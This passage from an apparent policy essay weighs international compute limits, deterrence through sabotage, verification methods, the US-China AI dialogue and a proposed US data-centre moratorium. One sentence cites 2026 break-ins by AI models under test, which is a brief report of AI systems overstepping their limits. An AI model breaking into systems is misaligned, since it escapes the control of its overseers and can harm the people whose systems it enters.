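The likelihood of an attack can also be a reason to rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps at first by secretly corrupting training runs and in the worst case by bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none should try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

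To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want governments to track chip shipments and inventories so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot acquire large numbers of chips.

MAIM directly supports compute monitoring, because a state cannot threaten a data centre it has not found. Most of the monitoring would be espionage, which needs nobody's consent. MAIM also provides a crude way to halt development, but a foreign government would hold the power to stop a company's work, and no law or shared standard determines when it may act.

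In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | An objection | A reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon | A small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates AI research |
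| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China would fear retaliation, and no single event tells it when to act | Vague threats can deter, and sabotage can start small |
| The United States then backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | Companies could move to fortified or scattered data centres | Moving would be slow and costly, and China might offer to slow down as well |

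Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will delay AI by six months or more. They also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American projects and the United States continues them anyway. That is alarming for a policy meant to keep the peace, although many such confrontations would end without a war.

Other specialists disagree about the first claim. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. He reasons that nobody could test a plan to destroy another country's whole arsenal at once, and that the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders who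 believe a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may attack even if they are wrong.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with other reasons for controlling AI. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the very strongest cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and stop them with a cyberattack instead of a missile. But weaker security also makes it easier for criminals to steal model weights, and the risk of such theft is one of the main security reasons for controlling AI.

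### The case for staying ahead

If superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, a country that can get there first has a strong reason to try. The American government has made its position clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that "we must stay ahead" in AI, as reported by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He called Chinese models dangerous, and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. On the same day Trump put the stakes more bluntly: "whoever wins SI wins". (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.)

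Bessent's point about defence applies even if no one dominates the world. The most advanced models can find software flaws before attackers do, and a country whose models were a year behind would have to defend itself with weaker tools.

A country that pauses alone gives its rival time to catch up, and even a shared limit on training could favour the country that is behind. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A ten-year halt would give China time to build chip factories, and the two countries might then resume training on nearly equal terms.

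Sceptics of a shared limit can also point to the record of arms treaties. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

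The record is better than this list suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and dozens of countries that could have built them never did. But these successes give only limited support to the case for an AI limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons, and both went on to build many more. Many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons were allies under American or Soviet protection. An AI limit would have to restrain the two leading AI powers, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it.

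Slowing down could even make conflict more likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AI becomes very powerful, when neither side knows what the other has. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed encourages companies to cut corners on safety. The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test support his point, but they give no reason to expect competitors to be open with one another.

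Fearon's argument also helps supporters of racing. If nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence, China has no need to attack, so racing is safer than Katzke and Futerman fear. But a lead that cannot overcome nuclear weapons is also worth less, so supporters of racing cannot use Fearon's argument to dismiss the danger of war while still claiming that the winner will rule the world.

### A worked example with no extinction

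A simple comparison shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that if two countries race, one of them will gain lasting dominance. For one of these countries:

- P is the chance that it wins;
- D is the value of winning, and also the loss if the rival wins;
- w is the extra chance of war that racing causes, and W is the cost of that war;
- v is the chance that the rival successfully cheats on a shared limit and gains dominance;
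- M is the cost of monitoring, including any secrets that inspectors learn.

Winning brings P × D on average and losing costs (1 − P) × D, a difference of (2P − 1) × D. The two policies are therefore worth

racing = (2P − 1) × D − w × W

mutual limit = −v × D − M

Neither formula includes extinction. If D is 100 units and W is 1,000, war is ten times as bad as losing the race. With v at 5% and M at 1 unit, the limit is worth −6 units. A leader with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain 40 units from racing, before subtracting the risk of war. Racing is worth 10 units if w is 3%, so the leader should race, but −10 if w is 5%, so the limit is better. The two policies are equal when w is 4.6%.

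If each country has an even chance of winning, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out. Racing is then worth −30 when w is 3% and −50 when w is 5%, so the limit is clearly better in both cases.

The table gives the smallest added chance of war at which a country should prefer the limit.

| Country's chance of winning the race (P) | Rival rarely cheats successfully (v = 1%) | v = 5% | v = 20% | v = 50% |
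|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Always prefers the limit | Always prefers the limit | Always prefers the limit | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

A laggard with a 30% chance of winning would accept a limit even with no danger of war, unless cheating was very easy. In this example, the leader's only reason to give up its advantage is fear of war. Both countries have to agree, so the limit depends on the leader accepting it. A laggard's enthusiasm for a treaty is therefore not evidence that the treaty is fair, nor is a leader's reluctance evidence that the leader is reckless.

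Each government decides by its own estimate of its chances of winning, and the two estimates need not add up to 100%. If both put their own chances at 60%, each would accept the limit only if the added war risk were at least 2.6%, although an outsider who thought them evenly matched would recommend it at 0.6%. Overconfidence on both sides can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both.

Better verification changes the leader's decision only when the leader already considers the danger of war almost large enough to accept a limit. With w at 3%, even perfect and free verification would raise the value of the limit only to zero, while racing would still be worth 10. If cheating would succeed 20% of the time, cutting that to 5% lowers the leader's threshold from 6.1% to 4.6%.

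Delaney's estimates suggest that w could be this large. If there is a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States carries on, and war follows in just over a quarter of those cases, w would reach 4.6%. But these are one analyst's judgements about an unprecedented situation, and people who think China would never attack will put w close to zero.

The formulas leave out the value a government might place on its own chance to cheat. They also assume that one country must win, though the two might stay close together for decades. In that case D would be small, and a rival would have little reason to attack. Scaling D and w down together hardly changes which policy is better until M becomes important. A country with little at stake has little reason either to race or to let inspectors in.

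### Three inspections or seven

Verification never brings v to zero, so governments must decide how much doubt they can tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and only a visit to the site could settle a doubtful case. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

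Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 doubtful tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have had about a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had about a 55% chance. Better seismology could have reduced the number of doubtful tremors, but a president would still have had to judge whether a 28% chance was enough. That judgment depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how badly the Soviet Union would suffer if caught, and how much Soviet inspectors might learn about American military sites.

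War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal, the one kind whose ban would have required inspections on foreign soil.

Whether an AI limit must wait for better verification is therefore partly a political question. Katzke and Futerman think that states which greatly fear a race will tolerate weaker checks. In the worked example, an evenly matched country facing a 5% chance of war should accept the limit even if its rival has a 49% chance of cheating successfully. With the same technology and treaty, the leader should accept no more than a 9% chance.

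### Warning without a limit

The article in War on the Rocks also examines a more modest bargain, reciprocal warning. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and allow monitoring of it. They could then train whatever they liked.

Under verification, each state would lose the chance to surprise its rival but would no longer have to prepare for every surprise its rival might attempt. A government that knows what its rival is training has less reason to assume the worst and launch an emergency programme, or an attack, because of a rumour.

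The worked example shows why a leader might accept reciprocal warning after rejecting a limit. When P, the leader's chance of winning, is 70% and w is 3%, racing is worth 10 units to the leader and the limit is worth −6. Suppose that declaring large runs lowers w to 2.5%, but loses the leader 1 unit and reveals enough to cut P to 69%. Racing with warning is then worth 38 − 25 − 1 = 12 units, slightly more than the 10 units from racing without it. If the declarations cut P below 68%, the leader should refuse to make them. The laggard gains from both the lower w and the lower P.

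The bargain of reciprocal warning makes most sense if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader who believes that three months of secrecy could win everything will not give it up. This is awkward for a case built on rivalry, because the argument against racing is strongest when superintelligence would be decisive. The bargain and the argument can still support each other if governments are unsure whether it would be, since a country that thinks a lead might be decisive, but is far from certain of winning, has reason to want warning.

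Reciprocal warning justifies monitoring and verification, but it neither includes nor requires a halt. Governments that had spent years checking one another's declarations would find it easier to agree on a limit later, because they would already know how well the checks worked.

### How one country could check on another

MIRI's draft agreement describes one possible set of checks, and governments would probably need to combine several kinds.

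| Method | How ready it is | What it could miss | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and spying | Available now for large sites | Small or scattered clusters | Nothing it could not already find out |
| Records of chip production and sales | The records exist, but governments would have to collect and compare them | Smuggled chips and secret factories | How many chips a country has |
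| Inspectors inside AI companies | Possible now if both governments agree | Undeclared sites | Code, research plans and security weaknesses |
| Logs of chip use and network traffic | Companies already keep them | False or missing entries | When experiments run and how much capacity is idle |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Untested between rival states | Work on undeclared chips | Code and data, unless the checks take place in a secure facility |
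| Cryptographic proofs produced by the chips | Not yet secure against a state that has the chips in its hands | Chips without the feature | Very little, if the proofs work as intended |

The last method is the most attractive in theory, because a chip could prove that it had stayed within a limit without revealing what it had computed. But a government that owned the chip could try to extract its secret keys or alter its memory with a laser, and might then produce false proofs. This is one reason many people think an international slowdown has to wait for years of research.

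Choussat and Khoja (2026) disagree in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation that Hendrycks directs. They propose that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, experiment records and data on chip use, but could not change anything. They would also work beside employees in offices and data centres, and could question them.

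AI companies already keep most of these records, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents search the records for suspicious activity, then review what the agents find. Choussat and Khoja think this would let governments enforce quite precise rules. To limit automated AI research, inspectors could look at the jobs that use the most chips and restrict how long agents work without supervision. They could also allow further training for medicine or safety but forbid it for other skills.

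That is an advantage over a simple cap on FLOP, which applies equally to a medical model and one that designs its own successor. But the method would work only at declared companies, so governments would still have to look for hidden ones. Choussat and Khoja propose that the leading chip makers hand over their production and sales records. Officials could compare the number of chips produced with the number at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for the missing ones. This should work for large projects as long as few companies make advanced chips. It will become harder as China builds its own supply chain, because Chinese officials could falsify the production records as well.

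Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal with the American and Russian inspections in which each side counted warheads at the other's bases. Those inspectors learned how many weapons the other side had, but not how to build better ones. An inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn how to build a better AI system. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies leak so much through departing staff and cyberattacks that inspections would reveal little more. They may be right about today's security, but an American official who is trying to stop the leaks is unlikely to see them as a reason to give inspectors access.

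### Chips that can only run models

Some checks would be unnecessary if data centres used chips that could run a finished model but not train a new one. A proposal from October 2026 is to produce these inference-only chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest converting some existing data centres for the same purpose and having inspectors confirm the change. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using AI during a halt to training, which would make the halt less disruptive. A country could also import large numbers of inference-only chips without alarming its rivals.

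It is difficult to build a chip that can run AI models but not train them, because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, so a designer could restrict the connections between chips instead. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that worked. Producing the attempts is inference, so a developer might do that part on restricted chips and update the weights on far fewer ordinary ones.

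Millions of ordinary chips already exist, so new designs would help only gradually unless governments also tracked the old ones. Inference-only chips would not prevent the misuse of existing models, and a large stock of them could make hacking attempts more effective.

### How much intrusion would states accept?

Even honest inspections can reveal a great deal of sensitive information. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. War on the Rocks points out that these details could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

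The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare mainly because access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building, as in biology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. AI is in some ways easier to monitor because a large data centre is conspicuous, but the same centre may serve customers, run commercial research and support the military on the same day.

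Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, and expect a superintelligence project to need dedicated infrastructure that spies could tell apart from normal AI development. This was doubtful in 2025 and is more doubtful now, since the companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to everyone else. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware. This might help with weapons, but it would not help governments judge a general-purpose model with both military and civilian uses.

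Better technology also solves only part of the problem. If inspectors use AI to detect cheating more reliably, the same AI can extract more secrets from what they collect. If the inspected country then releases less data, doubts about its compliance return, and politicians who dislike the agreement can demand more access. War on the Rocks suggests letting the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody knows whether such checks can be made reliable for AI data centres when the other government is hostile.

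The worked example gives a rough idea of how much intrusion would be worthwhile. M includes lost secrets, so the highest acceptable M is the most that a country should give up. If the added chance of war is 5%, an evenly matched country could accept an M of up to 45 units, nearly half the value of winning, while the leader could accept only 5. At 3%, the leader would reject inspections however small M was.

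Now suppose a race also brings a 1% chance of extinction, which the leader values at −10,000 units. At a 3% chance of war, the value of racing falls from 10 units to −90. The leader should then accept a limit even if inspections took away 30 units and the rival had a 50% chance of cheating successfully, because that combination is worth −80. Supporters of a strict treaty who believe in extinction risk can therefore tolerate very intrusive and very imperfect checks. A government that rejects their belief would be reasonable to refuse the same terms.

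If extinction risk is set aside, the leading country has good reason to accept only checks that reveal little, such as declarations of large training runs, records of chip sales and monitoring from outside. Inspectors inside companies would become acceptable if the two countries were nearly level, or if a frightening event made war seem more likely. Choussat and Khoja expect a shock of this kind, perhaps mass unemployment, terrorist attacks or AI agents that cause havoc in both countries. These dangers would give both governments a reason to slow down whoever was ahead. But a government might instead respond with domestic rules and better defences, which wouldn't need its rival's permission.

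### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI alongside trade in September. Xi visited Washington later that month, and he and Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said the next talks would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

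Bessent, who leads the American side, named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups among the possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added in a speech on 10 November that the countries expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. These topics concern misuse and accidents, and neither government had to accept an estimate of extinction risk to discuss them.

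An incident channel is much weaker than reciprocal warning. It lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but neither has to declare what it is training. It needs no inspectors, which is probably why the two countries could agree on it so quickly.

Even an incident channel would take preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. An agent that broke into computers in the other country would be an obvious one to include. California's usual 15-day deadline for such reports would be far too long for an attack in progress. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are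 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

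The rivalry continued throughout. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting, and China objected. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

The governments had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

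The same report covers a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what some American supporters of a narrow limit want. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident.

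Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreements might already be close to the most that relations between the US and China can support. He thinks China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. In the worked example, a limit is hardest to agree on in roughly this situation, because the leader still expects to win and the laggard has not given up.

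## Whether people with different reasons can support one regime

The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. People within one country can cooperate in the same way. A bank that fears hackers, a union that fears unemployment and a researcher who fears extinction could all support a register of large data centres. They would find it harder to agree on when to stop a training run or let it resume.

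### Agreement without a shared reason

Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, calls this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same decision without sharing a reason for it. Judges on a panel do this when they agree on who should win a case but not on the legal theory. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is another example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told of supporters with opposed ideologies who said they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

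Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed such agreements between researchers who study AI's present harms, like biased algorithms, and those who study its long-term dangers. They think the approach suits cases where a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Compute policy seems to meet the first condition, since estimates of extinction risk differ enormously and no experiment is likely to reconcile them soon. The urgency is more open to question, because someone who expects AI progress to stall has no reason to hurry. Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes urgency.

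They also describe three ways such an agreement can go wrong. It may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it may cover only a vague principle, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, which each side interprets differently. To avoid vagueness, they recommend agreeing on specific measures.

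A register of large data centres is a specific measure that needs few further decisions. Once a legislature has chosen a reporting threshold, officials can run the register for years without discussing why it exists. During a halt, somebody must keep deciding which work it covers, who deserves an exemption and whether the danger has passed. These decisions depend on the reason for the halt, so supporters again face the disagreement they set aside at the start.

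### What each reason would require

The table gives the rules that people would most naturally want if they had only one reason for controlling compute.

| Reason | What to monitor | Trigger for a halt | Length of the halt | Who is exempt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Large clusters, their customers and the security of model weights | A model gives attackers a large advantage and its developer cannot secure it | Weeks or months | People who defend computer systems or develop medical defences | Better safeguards or defences |
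| Rivalry | The rival's chips, data centres and largest training runs | The rival agrees to stop too | As long as the rival complies | Each side's own military, if it can get the exemption | A breach by the rival |
| Precaution | Large training runs and signs of new abilities | A plausible severe harm that milder measures cannot prevent | A fixed term, open to renewal | Work with little plausible danger | A review that finds the danger acceptable |
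| Jobs | Employment, and the compute that serves customers | Rapid job losses in exposed occupations | Until displaced workers have support | Uses that replace few workers | Laws on income, retraining or the sharing of profits |
| Concentrated power | Who controls compute, including government agencies | One company or agency is close to escaping outside control | Until somebody can check its power | Small developers and universities, but no government agency | Effective courts, legislatures or competitors |
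| Extinction | Any compute that could produce superintelligence, and research into training methods | Systems approach superintelligence, or immediately | Possibly decades | Small training runs, but no military projects | Strong evidence that people can control superintelligence |

All six reasons support keeping some record of where large clusters are and who controls them. The record is least useful to someone who cares only about jobs, since employment data would tell them more. Supporters could also agree on developing much of the verification technology. They might use the same tools to check that a rival is obeying a treaty, a company is keeping a safety promise, or a government agency is staying within the law.

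There is a little evidence that ordinary voters would join such a coalition. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that this research firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- government testing of AI systems;
- incident reporting by companies;
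- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on chips;
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more local control over data centres.

Engagious does not report how many people took part, and focus groups can't show how common a view is. The strongest measure on the list is the ability to halt, and the list includes nothing like a ban on training more capable models.

The six reasons conflict most sharply over military AI. A government that accepts a limit because of rivalry will want to exempt its own military systems, or at least keep inspectors away from them. Someone who fears extinction cannot accept this, because an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous in a military laboratory. Someone who fears concentrated power will also object, because the exemption would leave the most capable AI with people who already have an army.

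Supporters would also disagree about how long a halt should last. OpenAI's pause to improve its security lasted two weeks, whereas MIRI's proposed halt could last decades. A five-year compromise would be far too long for repairing a known weakness, and it might end with nobody any closer to controlling a superintelligence. An if-then commitment could settle in advance when a halt starts, but the two sides would still need to agree on when it ends.

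Limits on research have the narrowest support, because protecting jobs or stopping a particular kind of cyberattack is no reason to forbid a mathematician from publishing a paper. Some people want these limits because better methods make models cheaper to train. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence because it fears extinction, write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 on developing GPT-2, an early language model, and that an equivalent now costs about $73 to train. Cheaper chips account for part of this fall, but better methods contributed too. A ban on dangerous training that has to last for decades must therefore slow the discovery of better methods, as MIRI's draft does, while a six-month ban can ignore them.

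### The data-centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to build a coalition around several of these reasons. In March 2026 they announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill that would stop data centre construction and upgrades until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium continues until a new law "expressly terminates" it.

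In a summary that appears in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center*, the sponsors say they want to prevent a race to be the first country to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" or "build an AI that destroys the planet". They also mention deepfakes, electricity, water and mass surveillance. Human survival is one of their reasons, but a voter could ignore it and support the bill to keep electricity costs down. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

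Cohen (2026) suggests in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that opposition to data centres can unite Republican and Democratic communities, both rural and urban. Data centres became a major issue in the midterm elections, and two weeks later leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). Most members of both parties had rejected the idea in March, but it has gained ground since then.

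Electricity prices are a fragile reason for controlling AI, however. In March Trump invited technology companies to commit to generating their own power. If they do and household bills stop rising, many supporters of a moratorium may lose interest, although the AI systems will be as dangerous as before.

Combining several reasons can also make a halt last longer than any of its supporters intended. The bill's standards for future AI laws cover safety, protection for workers, electricity costs, and effects on communities and the environment, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers*. Suppose a halt ends only when four independent conditions are all met, and each has an even chance of being met within five years. The halt would end within that time in only about 6% of cases. If any one condition were enough, that figure would be about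 94%, but the most serious danger would quite possibly remain unsolved. Congress could lift the moratorium sooner by passing a weaker law, but the groups whose conditions it ignored would have reason to oppose it.

The moratorium could be expensive too. Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, reports on the conservative site Townhall that Sanders has acknowledged the risk of a recession and blamed the technology companies for it. A recession that reduced American output by 1% would cost about twice as much in a year as the cheaper halt in the earlier calculations. It would also put people out of work, although the bill aims to protect jobs.

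ControlAI fears extinction but opposes this kind of ban. Leahy and Alfour give two main reasons. A ban would not prevent superintelligence, because companies could improve their algorithms, use their existing data centres or build new ones abroad. It would also be "unilateral disarmament", since AI helps armies and economies and China would have no reason to follow. They instead want an international prohibition on superintelligence, with mutual verification and monitoring of chips. It would take effect only after enough countries had joined.

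These two objections are in tension. A ban harms the United States little if companies can easily make up for the missing data centres, but if it seriously weakens American AI, it must also slow American work towards superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour could reply that a ban might slow American companies enough that they lose their lead, but not enough to make anyone safe. That is plausible, but it depends on how much extra computing power matters compared with better algorithms, which they do not estimate.

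The bill would partly address the worry about moving abroad by restricting exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, but it could not stop China from using its own chips. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China.

### What the evidence on jobs can support

In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were worried about AI's effect on employment (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems.

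Polls also find support for a general pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proves the technology safe. This is good evidence that most Americans would not find a pause absurd, but weaker evidence that they would keep supporting one through a recession.

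So far, the effect on employment looks real but limited. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is a reason to track hiring closely and to help young people find work, but it does not show that AI caused all of it or that older workers will be affected next.

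Even if AI began to destroy jobs much faster, a halt to training would protect workers only indirectly, because employers can replace them with models that already exist. A freeze on data centres would help more directly by limiting how many copies of those models companies can run. But companies would still decide how to divide their existing chips, and they might serve fewer customers to keep training new models. Some workers would then keep their jobs longer, while the development that worries ControlAI continued.

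Delay could give governments time to arrange retraining or income support. But they can do both without stopping AI, so the argument from jobs supports a halt only if job losses come too quickly for those measures to work.

### Concentrated power

People who fear concentrated power have reason both to want compute under public control and to distrust whoever controls it. Leahy and Alfour quote the head of an AI company who finds it "somewhat awkward" to admit that such companies might use AI to seize power from governments. Legislators could learn from a register that one company was acquiring most of a country's computing power, and the ability to halt that company's work could stop it from using an unapproved system.

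But some controls would strengthen the largest companies. A ban on new data centres would make existing ones more valuable and prevent newcomers from building their own. Licences for large training runs could have a similar effect if only a few companies could afford the lawyers and inspections.

Governments can also abuse information about compute. In arguing for the moratorium, Ocasio-Cortez herself complains that immigration officers work with AI companies to watch Americans (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The loss of privacy depends on how closely officials monitor compute.

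| What officials record | What it helps them find | What it reveals about lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Location, size and owner of large clusters | Unusual concentrations of computing power | Companies' investment plans |
| Names of customers who rent many chips | Unknown groups that could train or run powerful models | Which companies, universities and campaign groups are doing large AI projects |
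| The type and size of each large job | Training above an agreed limit | Research priorities and commercial problems |
| Code, data and messages | Disguised training and plans to cheat | Trade secrets, private conversations and journalists' sources |

Someone who worries about companies' power may be content with the first two kinds of record. Other reasons require much more surveillance. Some cyberattacks need only a few rented chips, so catching attackers by tracking chip use would require officials to watch a great many ordinary customers. If algorithms keep improving, people who fear extinction will also want to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips could already cover a university department.

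Legislators can limit these drawbacks by setting a high reporting threshold, requiring a court order before officials read customers' data, and banning use of the register for unrelated purposes such as immigration enforcement. The register should also cover the government's data centres. Otherwise it would make companies easier to control without showing how the state's own power is growing.

Exemptions create another opportunity for abuse. During a halt, permission to keep training could be worth billions of dollars, and an official could use it to reward a friendly company. This danger is greater than the risk of arbitrary orders in an emergency, because requests for exemptions would keep coming throughout a long halt. Publishing every exemption and the reason for it would help, but governments will probably want to keep military ones secret.

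### How people respond to different reasons

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. One version of this claim is that the warnings fuel hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

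*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

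The headlines about existential risks raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

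In the second experiment, however, the headlines about existential risks lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so a large distracting effect on readers is unlikely. But people answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show how years of warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that those questions remain open.

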